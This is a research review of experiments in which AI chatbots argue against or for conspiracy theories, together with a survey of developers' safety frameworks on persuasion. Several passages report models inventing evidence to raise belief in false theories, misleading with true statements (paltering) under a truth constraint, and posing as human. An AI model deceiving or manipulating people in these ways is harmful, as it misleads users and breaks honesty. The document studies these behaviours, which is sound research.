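The 2024 article compares its standardised effects of 1.15 and 0.79 with an average of 0.16 from a meta-analysis of 273 effects of other interventions against conspiracy beliefs. The chatbot's effects are about five to seven times as large, but this ratio overstates its advantage. Everyone in the 2024 experiments started in the upper half of the scale, so their scores were close together, and dividing by a small spread produces a large standardised effect. A fall of 16.8 points and an effect of 1.15 imply a standard deviation of about 15 points (16.8 ÷ 1.15). With a standard deviation of 25, the same fall would give an effect of 0.67.

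The earlier interventions often had other aims as well. Some showed people arguments for a conspiracy theory and then debunked them, and others tried to make people more resistant to conspiracy theories in general. Some gave arguments against a theory to randomly chosen online workers, many of whom presumably did not believe it, so their belief could not fall much. The chatbot's effect size of 0.67 is still about four times the earlier interventions' 0.16, so its advantage is probably real but smaller than these figures suggest.

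### What does the persuading

Unlike a fact-check, a debunking chatbot converses, is polite, writes at length and has facts on almost any subject, and people may consider it neutral. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed these features one at a time to test which ones the chatbot's effect depends on. In their first experiment, 1,290 American conspiracy believers each had one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4.

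| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking conversation | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Rated statement leaves out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| First rating comes before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
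| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly differed from the standard one. An earlier preprint of *Just the facts*, with a sample of 1,297, called that version's effect null. The November 2026 paper finds a small fall in belief that is reliably above zero. But this experiment had no unrelated chat for comparison. In the team's next experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points after an unrelated chat, so some of the 3.8-point fall may also be chance.

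In *Just the Facts*, barring the model from using evidence and reasoning removed about two thirds of the effect, close to what Lin and colleagues found when they barred facts from political conversations. The instruction in *Just the Facts* was broader because it also ruled out counterarguments and logic, so the experiment cannot separate the contribution of facts from that of reasoning. The model was left to assert that the theory was false, and it used far more stories and metaphors and appealed more often to the harm that conspiracy theories do. The results suggest that anecdotes and empathy are poor substitutes for facts and reasoning.

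The two versions that changed the ratings address a subtler objection. The statement that participants rated often included the evidence they had cited, so someone might lower the rating after learning that one piece of evidence was wrong, while believing in the plot as firmly as before. But the fall in ratings was no smaller when the statement left out the evidence, as it should have been if this explained the result. The result also didn't depend on participants having just explained their reasons, which can by itself expose gaps in what a person knows.

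The shorter replies bear on the dispute over whether more facts make a chatbot more persuasive. The short version used 588 words per conversation, compared with 1,226 in the standard version, and made about 18 factual claims instead of 26. In the political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the short version would have been about 2.5 points less persuasive than the standard one. It instead did slightly better, though the difference was within the margin of error. Believers seem to need a few good answers to their own reasons more than a large number of facts.

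The experiment was too small to give any comparison a good chance of detecting a difference below 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. The results show that no single feature other than evidence and reasoning is necessary for a large effect, but politeness, length or framing may still contribute to it.

### One message instead of a conversation

The second experiment in *Just the Facts*, with 903 participants and GPT-5.2, tested whether the conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points among people who had the usual conversation, 11.8 points among those who received a single message answering the reasons they had written down, and 1.4 points among those who chatted about an unrelated topic. The researchers estimate that a single message keeps 79 per cent of the effect of a conversation, with a range from 58 per cent to slightly over 100 per cent.

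The gap of about three points is almost exactly the advantage that conversation had over written messages from GPT-4o in the *Science* experiments on politics. People were also less likely to drop out after a single message (0.8 per cent) than during a conversation (5.1 per cent). A single message may well be the better way to correct false beliefs among people who aren't paid to stay.

The message was still personal, because participants had first explained why they believed the theory. Replying to reasons a person has given is closer to what a good teacher or doctor does than to the personalisation that added little in political persuasion.

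Participants' own explanations support the same conclusion. The researchers asked them what they had or had not found persuasive, and larger reductions in belief were more strongly associated with praise for facts and arguments than with praise for rapport or storytelling. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because people are not always good judges of what changed their minds. Costello and colleagues conclude that a person could do about as well with the same evidence ready. In practice nobody has it ready, since a debunker can't know in advance which of hundreds of theories a stranger will bring up, or why.

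### Whether it helps to be an AI

Another possible explanation is that people defer to a machine they regard as impartial. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* with 955 participants, some of whom believed they were talking to a human expert. The conversations worked about equally well whether participants thought their partner was an expert or an AI.

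Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected debunking on health topics to work better when people knew they were talking to an AI, because being corrected by another person might feel more embarrassing. Their final sample was 554 people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the theory for three rounds. One group knew it was an AI, and another thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To keep up the pretence, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours.

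Compared with a chat about the fire department, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.9 points when the partner was labeled an AI and by 13.8 points when it was labeled a human. Participants rated the partner as more neutral when they thought it was a person, and as more of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves when they thought it was an AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite.

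The human advantage may be smaller than it looks. The researchers excluded 87 people who suspected that their human partner was a machine, and those who remained may have been more trusting in general. A second copy of Claude rewrote the replies in both groups to sound more human, which made them blunter. Participants may have found that bluntness stranger in an AI. But even if the advantage disappeared, as in the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, deference to a machine could not explain why the debunking works.

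Trust in AI still makes some difference. *Just the Facts* pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that each additional point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with 2.1 points more debunking. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still moved by 10.7 points. Telling people that the AI was meant to change their minds also did little to weaken the effect, so operators have little need to hide a chatbot's purpose. Presenting it as human might add several points, at least on health, but would give people a false belief about who they were talking to.

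### Theories about events still unfolding

Evidence-based debunking is probably hardest just after a shocking event, when little evidence exists, but that is also when it could be most useful. Within a week of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, half of Americans in a representative survey had heard the claim that the attack was staged, and 11 per cent believed it.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one run in the days after that attack and the other about a week after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analysis covered 472 people in the first and 1,042 in the second, all with conspiratorial beliefs about the event. Half talked for at least five rounds with a Google Gemini model instructed to talk them out of the theory.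 A quarter read a fact-checked list of 15 points about the event, with sources, and a quarter debated cats and dogs with the model.

Compared with the chat about pets, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list did only about one point better than the chat about pets. Since both the list and the conversation offered information about the event, this is some of the best evidence that answering a person's own reasons makes debunking more effective. But a list is also less engaging than a conversation and includes no conclusion, which could explain some of the difference.

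The model adapted to how much investigators had made public. Almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts than it did in conversations about classic theories. It more often urged people to wait for evidence, pointed them to credible sources, or asked what would change their minds. After Kirk's murder, when more was known, its approach was much closer to the usual one. The effects on belief were nearly equal in the two cases, so a debunker with few facts to offer can apparently still weaken beliefs somewhat by advising patience. But the researchers did not randomly vary the approach, and beliefs a few days old may simply be easier to change.

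Debunking at this stage can also introduce errors. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, Gemini wrongly told people that he had not been murdered. The analysis included these conversations, but removing them made no real difference to the immediate effects. A list that someone has checked avoids such errors. Early suspicion is also sometimes justified, so a fall in belief within days of an event is a less certain gain than a fall in belief that the moon landings were faked. At that point, it is safer to say that nobody knows yet than to say that something didn't happen.

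It is uncertain whether debunking gives lasting protection against later conspiracy theories. Two months after the first attack on Trump, a second gunman hid on Trump's property. Among 270 believers who returned for a survey about the second incident, those who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that the truth would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked 872 returning believers about a mass shooting at a Michigan church and found no such protection. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned.

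### Stolen elections and antisemitic plots

The 2024 experiments already gave some reason to doubt that evidence is less effective against conspiracy theories tied to party or prejudice. Belief in fraud at the 2020 presidential election fell by 10.6 points more in the debunking group than in the control group, and belief in theories about COVID-19 fell by 11.8 points more. The Associated Press article that Lavigne and colleagues tested lowered belief in fraud claims by about 7 points on the same scale, but their participants included many people who had never believed the claims.

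*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) focused on this theory in two experiments before the 2024 election. All 1,802 participants were Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Each described a specific claim. One version of the AI fact-checked it with information tailored to the claim, and another also appealed to the participant's values. Both lowered confidence in the claim more than an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong. The two versions did not differ significantly, which fits the finding in *Just the Facts* that evidence accounts for most of the effect.

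Belief in the fraud claim fell most among the people who had most firmly denied the election result. This is encouraging, but it does not establish that committed deniers are easier to persuade than waverers, because people at the top of a scale have the most room to move down. People who believe one claim of fraud less may still distrust elections because of other claims or what party leaders say after the next defeat.

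Antisemitic theories are an even harder case, because they blame a group whom the believer may already dislike. In a preregistered experiment with 1,224 American adults who endorsed such a theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against it. Belief fell substantially compared with two control groups, and participants who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews became more favourable towards them. This change in attitude is unusual, because the fact-checks that Coppock and colleagues studied changed feelings far less than beliefs.

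### Deeply held beliefs

The effects varied a good deal around the average. In the 2024 experiments, people who rated their theory as extremely important to their view of the world moved by 5.8 points, with a margin of error that reached almost to zero. *Just the Facts* found a larger effect of 9.8 points among people who gave their theory high importance, compared with 14.7 among everyone else, but the difference between these two groups could have been due to chance.

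Oktar, a researcher whom Nautilus interviewed, expects information to do little against a belief that ties someone to a family, a church or a political group, because they would lose more than a theory by giving it up. *Just the Facts* offers a partial test. Before the conversation, participants said how many people close to them shared their belief. The conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points among the quarter with the most agreement around them, compared with about 13 on average. This fits what Oktar would predict, but it may be noise, since there was no clear trend across the whole scale. Participants also reported only how many people agreed with them, not what would happen if they themselves stopped agreeing.

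Openness to evidence seems to matter more than social surroundings. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking moved about 3.7 points further for each standard deviation, although they took the test after the conversation. People who thought the counterarguments they had heard before were weak moved less. Having heard many counterarguments made no detectable difference, which is a little surprising if the chatbot works by telling people things they didn't know, unless most of the earlier arguments had missed the point.

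### Who would talk to a debunking bot

Everyone in these experiments had volunteered to take a paid survey, and almost all were American. Ballot and colleagues also selected people who had used a chatbot before. Active members of conspiracy groups are probably rare in such samples, and Costello and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether the method would work on them.

The main outcome is also self-reported, so participants who guessed what the researchers wanted could have lowered their ratings to please them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues argue that this seldom distorts anonymous online experiments, and that nobody would remember to keep it up a month or two later. Their Trump experiment gives some further reassurance, because the conversation did not change trust in the official explanation, which participants eager to please might also have raised.

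There is less evidence about behaviour. In the second 2024 experiment, the debunking group was more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted the theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it, but nobody checked whether participants unfollowed anyone. Intentions to join a protest supporting the theory did not clearly change, perhaps because few people had meant to protest to begin with.

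The largest obstacle to using these chatbots is that believers have to talk to them, and Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to. They suggest showing AI-written summaries to people who search for a conspiracy theory, having AI-run accounts reply to posts, or offering incentives. In Graham and Porter's experiments, small payments persuaded more people to read fact-checks, but paying every believer for a conversation is hardly practical. Distrust would further reduce the number of willing participants. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

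A separate debunking bot may not be necessary. Many people already use chatbots for other things, and some of them will bring up a theory they half believe. In *Just the Facts*, a model instructed only to inform lowered belief as much as one instructed to persuade, so an ordinary assistant could have much the same effect if it answered the person's reasons accurately. It would have to disagree with users who had not asked for disagreement, and they could close the window or look for a more agreeable chatbot. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that a model told to argue for a conspiracy theory can raise belief in it just as readily as a model told to argue against it can lower belief.

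## AI arguing for and against the same false claims

In the debunking experiments, the AI always argued against the conspiracy theory, so its success may have had little to do with being right. A model that argues well might be just as persuasive when arguing for the theory. If truth lacks the advantage that Mill's argument relies on, an AI that promotes a theory could undo the effect of one that debunks it.

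Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in a paper they revised in July 2026. In each experiment, participants named a conspiracy theory, and the researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. The researchers also changed the model or its instructions between experiments, so the study also tests restriction.

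| Experiment | Participants | Model | Instruction on truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,092 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | May invent evidence |
| 2 | 814 | Standard GPT-4o | May invent evidence |
| 3 | 818 | Standard GPT-4o | Must use only accurate arguments |
| 4 | 1,272 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Grok 4 | May invent evidence |

The debunking AI had the same instructions as the AI promoting the false claims, except for which side to argue, so it was also free to make things up in three of the four experiments. Participants sent four or five messages on average. The median conversation lasted between five and six minutes in the first three experiments and nearly ten in the fourth.

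### Why the participants were undecided

Recruiting believers, as the 2024 debunking experiments did, would have made this comparison unfair. Someone who starts at 90 on a 0–100 scale can fall by 90 points but rise by only 10, so debunking would look stronger even if the two sides argued equally well.

The researchers asked people to describe a theory they were unsure about and give their reasons for believing and doubting it. GPT-4o checked that the answer sounded undecided, and anyone who failed could try once more. Only people who then rated the theory between 25 and 75 took part. This left roughly as much room to raise their belief as to lower it, but the results don't apply to people who have already made up their minds.

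Participants also chose their own theories, and not all of these are clearly false. Common topics included the claim that the moon landing was faked, but also the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is still seriously disputed. The study treats arguing against a theory as the truthful side, which is reasonable for most of the topics, but the comparison is not purely between truth and falsehood.

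### Similar effects in both directions

In the first experiment, the AI raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o and also found effects of similar size in both directions. OpenAI's safeguards did not stop that model from promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to.

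None of the experiments had a control group that chatted about something else, so the 25.7-point gap between the two groups in the first experiment is more certain than its split into a rise and a fall. If people tend to give a rating two points lower when asked a second time, the real effects would be a rise of 15.6 and a fall of 10.1. The two effects are only roughly similar in size, but nothing suggests that the AI was much weaker when it argued for the theory.

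Debunking produced more very large changes, such as shifts of 40 points or more. Since the averages were similar, the rest of the debunking group presumably moved less than their counterparts. The researchers think truth may have an advantage in producing lasting or consequential changes of mind, though they say this needs more research. One possible reason is that a single fact can disprove a false theory, while there is seldom an equally decisive fact in its favour.

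People rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's, said it told them more that was new, and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to the misleading one. This is partly because an invented fact is bound to be new to the listener, and an AI that supports a theory someone has just brought up will seem friendlier than one that attacks it. But a company that judges its chatbot by users' ratings could end up preferring a version that misleads them.

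An earlier version of the paper, which covered only the first three experiments, also examined whose beliefs changed most. Among people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories in general, the AI was less effective at debunking relative to how effectively it could mislead them. Participants' prior trust in AI did not consistently affect how the two compared.

### When truth has an advantage

Some earlier evidence suggested that AI can persuade people of falsehoods at least as well as truths. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,199 Americans rated 20 true or false statements, read feedback from an AI on each, and could then change their ratings. Deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones.

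A later set of experiments suggests that the answer depends on how sure people are initially. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with one correct answer. Participants chose an answer, rated their confidence in it, and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an LLM. The adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, whether true or false.

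Jones and colleagues pooled only the conversations in which the LLM's record gave no clue to whether it was arguing for the truth, because an adviser that has been right four times in a row may seem more believable the fifth time. In the 677 of these conversations where the LLM disagreed with the participant, it persuaded them 81 per cent of the time when it argued for the truth and 71 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. This advantage for the truth grew with participants' confidence. In the fitted model, it was about 1 percentage point for someone 50 per cent confident in their answer and about 17 points for someone 90 per cent confident.

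These figures help explain the near-equal effects that Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found, but the two confidence scales differ. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, zero confidence means a pure guess, which is equivalent to 50 on the conspiracy study's belief scale. Fifty per cent confidence is equivalent to 25 or 75. Everyone in the conspiracy study started between 25 and 75, where the model predicts hardly any advantage for truth.

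Confidence protected people from persuasion mainly when they were right. An LLM arguing for a false answer won over an estimated 82 per cent of people who were 50 per cent confident in the correct answer, but only 60 per cent of those who were 90 per cent confident. Among people whose own answer was wrong, confidence made less difference (83 against 77 per cent). Many confident answers were wrong, including 45 per cent of those that participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence. The researchers had chosen difficult questions, so the share in everyday life may well be lower.

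The advantage of true claims also seems to depend on discussion. Some participants got only a one-line message saying that a particular answer was correct. Among people who never learned whether the adviser had been right, true messages succeeded 25 per cent of the time and false ones 32 per cent, compared with 81 and 48 per cent in conversations. Mill would have expected something like this, since a false position has to survive questions and objections in a conversation.

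In the last experiment, some advisers were other participants. They persuaded people 65 per cent of the time with true answers and 33 per cent with false ones, compared with 78 and 63 per cent for GPT-5. The AI's smaller gap might mean that it defends false answers more smoothly than people do, but the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. The human advisers did worst when they had to argue for a false answer they disagreed with, succeeding only 26 per cent of the time. People seem to find it hard to argue well for something they think is untrue, and listeners may lose that protection when a machine is arguing.

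Undecided people are the most open to persuasion and, on this evidence, the truth helps them least. Counterspeech can still reach them, but someone has to make sure they encounter an accurate AI and, preferably, not a misleading one.

### Correcting people after the AI has misled them

Everyone who had talked with the misleading AI received a correction in two stages, because it would have been unethical to leave them believing what it had made up. First, they read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. Then they talked with a new copy of GPT-4o that had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the instructions to mislead. It was instructed to find and rebut each false claim.

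One participant was unsure about chemtrails, the theory that the trails behind aircraft are secretly sprayed chemicals. They rated the theory at 49 before the first conversation, 99 after it and 10 after the correction. In Simmons's terms, the correction effect was 89 points (99 − 10). The misinformation persistence effect was negative, because the participant ended 39 points below where they started.

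The chemtrails case is extreme, but the direction is typical. After the correction, people who had talked with the misleading AI usually believed the theory less than they had at the outset. The correction worked better than ordinary fact-checks do, perhaps because it answered the exact arguments each person had heard. It reduced belief below its starting level because rebutting the false claims also made a case against the theory itself.

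The correction had other advantages that few real corrections have. It arrived within minutes, every participant received it, and the AI could draw on the whole misleading conversation. Participants had also just confirmed that they had probably heard false claims, which may have made them feel they ought to lower their rating.

Because every participant was corrected, the study can't show how long the misleading conversation's effect would have lasted without a correction, or whether a correction a week later would have worked as well. The accurate AI also always came second. To find out whether people who hear both sides end up believing the truth, researchers would also have to test the reverse order, debunking a theory first and then having an AI promote it.

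People who never receive a correction may not become more careful. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, an LLM tried to talk participants out of the answer they were most sure of, which was always correct. Among participants who had received no feedback, it succeeded 48 per cent of the time if it had been wrong in all four earlier conversations and 38 per cent if it had been right in all four. The difference may be chance, but the bad record clearly did not make people more cautious. When the researchers told participants the right answer after each conversation, the LLM with the bad record succeeded only 21 per cent of the time.

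### What a truth constraint changes

The third experiment used the standard GPT-4o again, but the model was no longer allowed to invent evidence and was told to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.2 points. Arguing for the theory raised belief by only 4.8 points, about two thirds less than in the first experiment.

The constraint reduced the effect in two ways. The model didn't really promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Often it began by arguing for the theory, then argued against it as it brought in accurate information. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average, so some people assigned to be misled received an effective debunking instead.

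The rest of the conversations still promoted the theory, but less effectively. The overall average of 4.8 points implies that they raised belief by about 8 points, roughly 40 per cent less than in the first experiment. The detailed figures for this experiment come from the earlier version of the paper, which reports a larger reduction of 58 to 67 per cent among these conversations. That reduction is hard to reconcile with the same version's averages. By either calculation, the instruction considerably weakened the misleading AI while barely reducing the debunking AI's effect.

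Requiring AI to be truthful is a restriction with unusually few drawbacks, because counterspeech loses little if it has to be accurate. That is also a reason to impose the requirement on debunkers. When the AI was free to invent evidence, it made inaccurate claims even when debunking. In the first experiment, 10 per cent of the claims in debunking conversations scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 19.7 per cent when the AI promoted the theory.

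The effect of the constraint is uncertain because it comes from comparing separate experiments, and the people in the third were on average about 11 years younger than those in the first two. Age can't explain why debunking beat promotion within the third experiment, because the researchers randomly assigned people to those two groups. They did not preregister the third experiment separately, and the revised paper labels its results exploratory.

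The turn against the theory may also be less common in other models. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 sometimes openly gave up a false answer it was supposed to defend. On the questions later reused with GPT-5, it did so in 4.6 per cent of conversations where its assigned answer was false. GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. Neither model was under a truth constraint, but a model that follows instructions more reliably may also be less likely to start debunking when told to mislead.

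A truth constraint works only if the model's operator wants it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues wrote the constraint themselves, and their participants had no reason to try to bypass it.

### Misleading people with true statements

The constrained AI still raised belief somewhat, even though its claims were about as accurate as the debunking AI's. The researchers attribute this to paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. For example, aircraft do release chemicals into clouds to make rain, and the trails behind jets can last for hours, but mentioning these facts together in a conversation about chemtrails suggests something false. An AI can also stress the suggestive facts about an event and leave out the context that explains them.

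To measure accuracy, the researchers used AI to split the conversations into separate factual claims and check them online. Each claim received a score from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The table gives the average scores from the earlier version of the paper. It also gives the average rise in belief for the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims.

| Experiment | Accuracy when debunking | Accuracy when promoting | Rise in belief in the most accurate quarter |
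|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safeguards removed) | 79 | 70 | 13.4 points |
| 2 (standard model) | 89 | 77 | 9.7 points |
| 3 (truth constraint) | 91 | 90 | 8.2 points |

Even in the first experiment, the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations raised belief almost as much as the average one, so the AI didn't need many falsehoods to persuade. But the researchers did not randomly assign accuracy within an experiment. The theories that an AI can support with accurate evidence may be the more plausible ones, such as the laboratory hypothesis. Some of the rise in belief may therefore have been reasonable, and paltering may not explain every gain under the truth constraint.

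Paltering is hard to police because no single sentence is false. A fact-checker checking the chemtrails example claim by claim would pass both statements, and so would the study's automated check. People also find paltering hard to recognise. Two researchers on Jones and colleagues' team independently labeled a sample of conversations, and they agreed less often about which contained misleading statements than about any other feature. A stronger truth constraint would have to cover the overall impression a reply leaves, which is much harder to check than individual facts.

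Models that are free to lie seldom rely on paltering (misleading with true statements) alone. Of 3,563 conversations in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, only 51 contained misleading statements without any false ones. Models seem to palter mostly when they have to persuade but can't make things up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also point out that GPT-4o must have been able to tell which claims were false, since it largely avoided them once instructed to. Many of its false claims in the earlier experiments were therefore not honest mistakes.

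Ordinary training can make paltering more common even when nobody asks a model to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give replies that evaluators rate highly. On one set of tests, paltering increased by 57.8 per cent, and the share of replies with a perfect rating also rose. On a set about political neutrality, paltering increased by only 4.1 per cent. People preferred the misleading AI in the conspiracy study, which suggests that training on people's preferences may reward a model for leaving out facts that would make its answer less appealing.

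### Four models from early 2026

The fourth experiment again used the original instructions, which allowed the models to invent evidence, but tested newer models from four companies with their standard safeguards. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. The others generally complied, with Claude Opus 4.6 doing so in 97 per cent of cases.

The researchers drew on a method from *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) to judge whether a model had tried to persuade. In this method, another AI reads each conversation and decides whether it contains an attempt at persuasion. Its judgments matched those of human readers 84 per cent of the time. The paper also found that many leading models would argue for conspiracy theories when simply asked, although their developers' policies forbid it.

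GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build a capable model that almost never promotes conspiracy theories. Its refusals don't seem to make it a worse debunker, since it debunked effectively in *Just the Facts*. But three competing models from about the same time complied with requests to promote the theories, as had its predecessor GPT-4o, so someone who wanted to spread one could have switched to another company's chatbot.

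A model that refuses one kind of harmful persuasion may accept another. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would argue for things like radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never did, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Since Anthropic's models could evidently refuse harmful persuasion, Claude Opus 4.6's high compliance on conspiracy theories probably reflects the company's choice of what the model should refuse. That choice has some justification, because a blanket refusal to argue for conspiracy theories would also stop a model from making the best case for one that might be true. A truth constraint would allow that case as long as the evidence was accurate.

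Newer models have since replaced all four, so these results are a poor guide to which chatbots refuse today. The finding that persuasive power helps both sides is less likely to become outdated, because it held for several models from different companies. When those models complied, their arguments against false claims were not consistently more persuasive than their arguments for them.

### What people would post

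The fourth experiment also measured whether people would pass on what they had heard. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a public social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. Five AI models rated each post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it). The researchers subtracted 50 from the rating, so that posts against the theory had negative scores, and multiplied the result by the likelihood of sharing. A post rated 80 that its writer had a 50 per cent chance of sharing would score 15 (30 × 0.5).

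Debunking a conspiracy theory had a large effect on what people would post, while promoting one had little. Someone whom an AI has talked into a conspiracy theory may still worry about looking foolish in public, while someone who has just learned that a theory is false has less reason to keep quiet about it. This is one of the study's better results for counterspeech, because it suggests that the effects of a debunking conversation could spread to people who never talked to the AI.

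Some of the difference could come from refusals. The main analysis groups conversations by what the model was told to do, so the group meant to be misled includes people to whom GPT-5.2 refused to promote anything. The posts were also hypothetical. Participants wrote them for the researchers right after the conversation, while the arguments were fresh, and had no replies from friends or strangers to face. A false belief can also do harm without being shared, for example by leading someone to refuse a vaccine.

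## Refusals and truthfulness rules built into models

Refusal training probably explains why GPT-5.2 rarely promoted conspiracy theories while competing models usually did, but it is only one way to restrict persuasion. The five main methods of restriction act at different points.

| Method | When it acts | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Before use, as a condition of access | The company lists what customers may not do, such as running an influence operation |
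| Refusal training | Before release | The developer changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests |
| System instruction | At the start of each conversation | Whoever builds the product gives the model rules, such as to argue only with accurate claims |
| Output classifier | While the model replies | A second model checks the reply and can block it |
| Account ban | After misuse | The company cuts off a customer whose activity breaks the policy |

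A usage policy gives the company grounds to close an account, but it stops nobody by itself. Refusal training and classifiers mostly work on one conversation at a time, and a request for a persuasive post about a tax looks the same whether it comes from a student or from someone with 500 fake accounts. Monitoring across many conversations can reveal the fake accounts, but by then some of the posts will already be online. System instructions, such as the truth constraint that weakened GPT-4o's promotion of conspiracy theories, are the easiest rules to add and remove.

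Large developers combine these methods. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an outline from November 2026, covers model alignment, safeguards that block output, and monitoring. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes safety training, monitoring, account moderation, and user verification.

### OpenAI's changing treatment of persuasion

Google's document is one of several safety frameworks in which developers set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In its first framework, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and graded each risk from low to critical.

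In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories of risk tracked under its *Preparedness Framework*. The second version (2025) tracks three categories, which are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is also missing from a second list of risks that OpenAI is still researching. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

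This replaced a test of a model's capabilities with rules on how people may use it. No threshold in the 2025 framework would require extra safeguards just because OpenAI's next model was twice as persuasive as its last. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that covering persuasion had been one of the best things about the original framework and that other companies' frameworks didn't do so. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules.

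The Model Spec is also weaker evidence of what models do than a test would be. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) concedes that the models people use do not yet fully reflect it, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it partly a target. The framework's summary of the rule, which thezvi quotes, bars using OpenAI's products to manipulate political views. That leaves room for open political argument, and OpenAI's models argued for their assigned side in every conversation that Chen and colleagues ran.

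OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and mentions influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

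That argument has some force, because an influence operation can consist of thousands of requests that look harmless one at a time. But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun. Without tiers, outsiders also can't tell what level of persuasive ability would make OpenAI hold back a model.

OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing its most serious risks. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) attributes the rewrite to a model's hacking abilities, not to persuasion. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version.

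### Google's manipulation threshold and Anthropic's rules

Google moved in the opposite direction five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, meaning a level of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to show in a detailed review that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

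The current version of the framework, from April 2026, keeps the level, but Google labels it exploratory and warns that the definition may change substantially. The same update introduced lower "tracked" levels to catch less extreme risks sooner, but none for manipulation. Google doesn't say how large a change in belief would count as substantial. Chatbots have moved people by around 10 points in several political experiments, and it is unclear from the definition whether that is close to the threshold or far below it.

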